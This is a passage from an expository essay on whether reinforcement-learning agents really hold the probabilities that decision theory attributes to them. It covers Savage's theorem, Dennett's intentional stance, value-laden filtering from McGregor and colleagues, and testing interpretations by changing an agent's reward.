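The theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment. It compares the agent with a policy designed for the domain it is in, which would take the correct arm immediately. No agent that has to discover the domain can do that in ForkWorld, because the corridor provides no evidence, so none comes close enough for the theorem to apply. The experiment does show that these agents store what they have found out. Some of their failures seem unrelated to memory, since a recurrent network that was told the domain reached the goal in only 78% of the episodes.

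### Do these agents really have the beliefs?

Savage's theorem shows that we can describe a consistent agent as maximising expected utility, but it doesn't follow that the agent has the probabilities in that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* attributes this objection to Lyle Zynda (2000) and to Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg (2011), among others, and explains it in two ways.

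An agent's preferences might satisfy the axioms but have little to do with its actual beliefs. For example, an engineer could compute the best policy for the tiger problem from her own probabilities and give an agent only the resulting table of actions. The agent's choices would fit a probability of 0.97, even though only the engineer's calculation used that number.

A different description might also fit the agent's psychology better. In the tiger problem, the probability 0.97 and the rule of maximising expected reward together explain why the agent opens a door. So do the counter value n = 2 and a rule that assigns a weight to each outcome for each value of n. The probability is unique only if we have already decided to explain the choice by the rule of maximising expected reward.

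Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) raise the opposite objection, that there can be belief without preference. They imagine a monk who has opinions about how probable things are but doesn't prefer any outcome to any other, so his choices can't reveal his opinions. A reward-free explorer that has finished exploring but hasn't yet been given a reward is in a similar position. It may have excellent estimates for every door but no reason to choose any of them. A defender of the choice-based view can reply that the explorer would choose in a certain way if it had a reward, but the monk may have no such disposition.

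*Interpretivists* don't think anything more has to lie behind the description. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called explaining a system by its beliefs and goals the *intentional stance*. An observer can choose to adopt this stance, and it is more useful for some systems than for others. On this view, if attributing a belief of 0.97 to the agent in the tiger problem predicts what it will do, it is a mistake to ask whether the agent "really" stores that number.

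In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) express part of this idea mathematically. They interpret a system by imagining an environment, which represents what the system believes, and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability that success occurs at least once.

They prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation. For example, a robot that always drives east can be interpreted as believing that driving in any other direction would make success impossible. Every deterministic system even has an interpretation under which its behaviour is the only optimal one. Two permissible interpretations of the same system can have almost nothing in common, whereas Savage's utilities can differ only in their zero point and unit.

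More surprisingly, McGregor and colleagues show that an agent's choices can fit an updating rule they call *value-laden filtering*. This rule conditions on what the system has observed and also on not having succeeded yet, whether or not that is true. Suppose the robot drops a parcel down a chute and can't see whether it reaches the depot, which happens with probability 0.9. If the parcel arrived, door A leads to another successful delivery. If it didn't, door B leads to a second chance. Since only one success counts, the robot should take door B. It therefore acts as if it were certain that the parcel had missed, although the probability of this is only 0.1. They also show that the same system can be interpreted as updating by ordinary Bayesian filtering if the imagined environment is redefined so that success can happen only once.

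Limited memory can rule out both. Suppose a driver must go straight at one junction and turn at the next, but the junctions look the same and she can't remember whether she has passed one. She always fails if she follows a fixed rule, but succeeds a quarter of the time if she tosses a coin at each junction. McGregor and colleagues analyse a problem of this kind and find that no interpretation of the optimal policy updates by value-laden filtering. The problem also fits badly into Savage's theory, because whether the driver is at the second junction depends on what she did at the first.

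### Changing the reward

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't yet distinguish useful interpretations from trivial ones, and they suspect that the answer involves limits on computation. For planners, changing the reward already excludes many trivial interpretations. If an observer claims that the robot thinks every direction but east is hopeless, this predicts its behaviour only while it keeps driving east. When it receives a new reward and turns north, the observer has to invent a new belief. An observer who instead claims that the robot considers B twice as probable as C can keep that claim and use it to predict what the robot will do for the new reward.

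The agent with the engineer's table fails this test, because its actions stay the same when the penalty for meeting the tiger rises from 100 to 500. The engineer could add a table for every penalty, but together these tables would contain the information in b. An interpretivist can then say that the agent believes what the tables imply. A realist may still want to know what happens inside the agent, and would look for the kind of evidence that probes and interventions provide for transformers.

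Changing the reward doesn't test how the agent learns. On any given day, the robot that refits its best value after every trip would do well for each new reward, and its choices would fit a single probability. To find out whether it updates by conditioning, the observer has to ask for its betting prices both before and after the trip.
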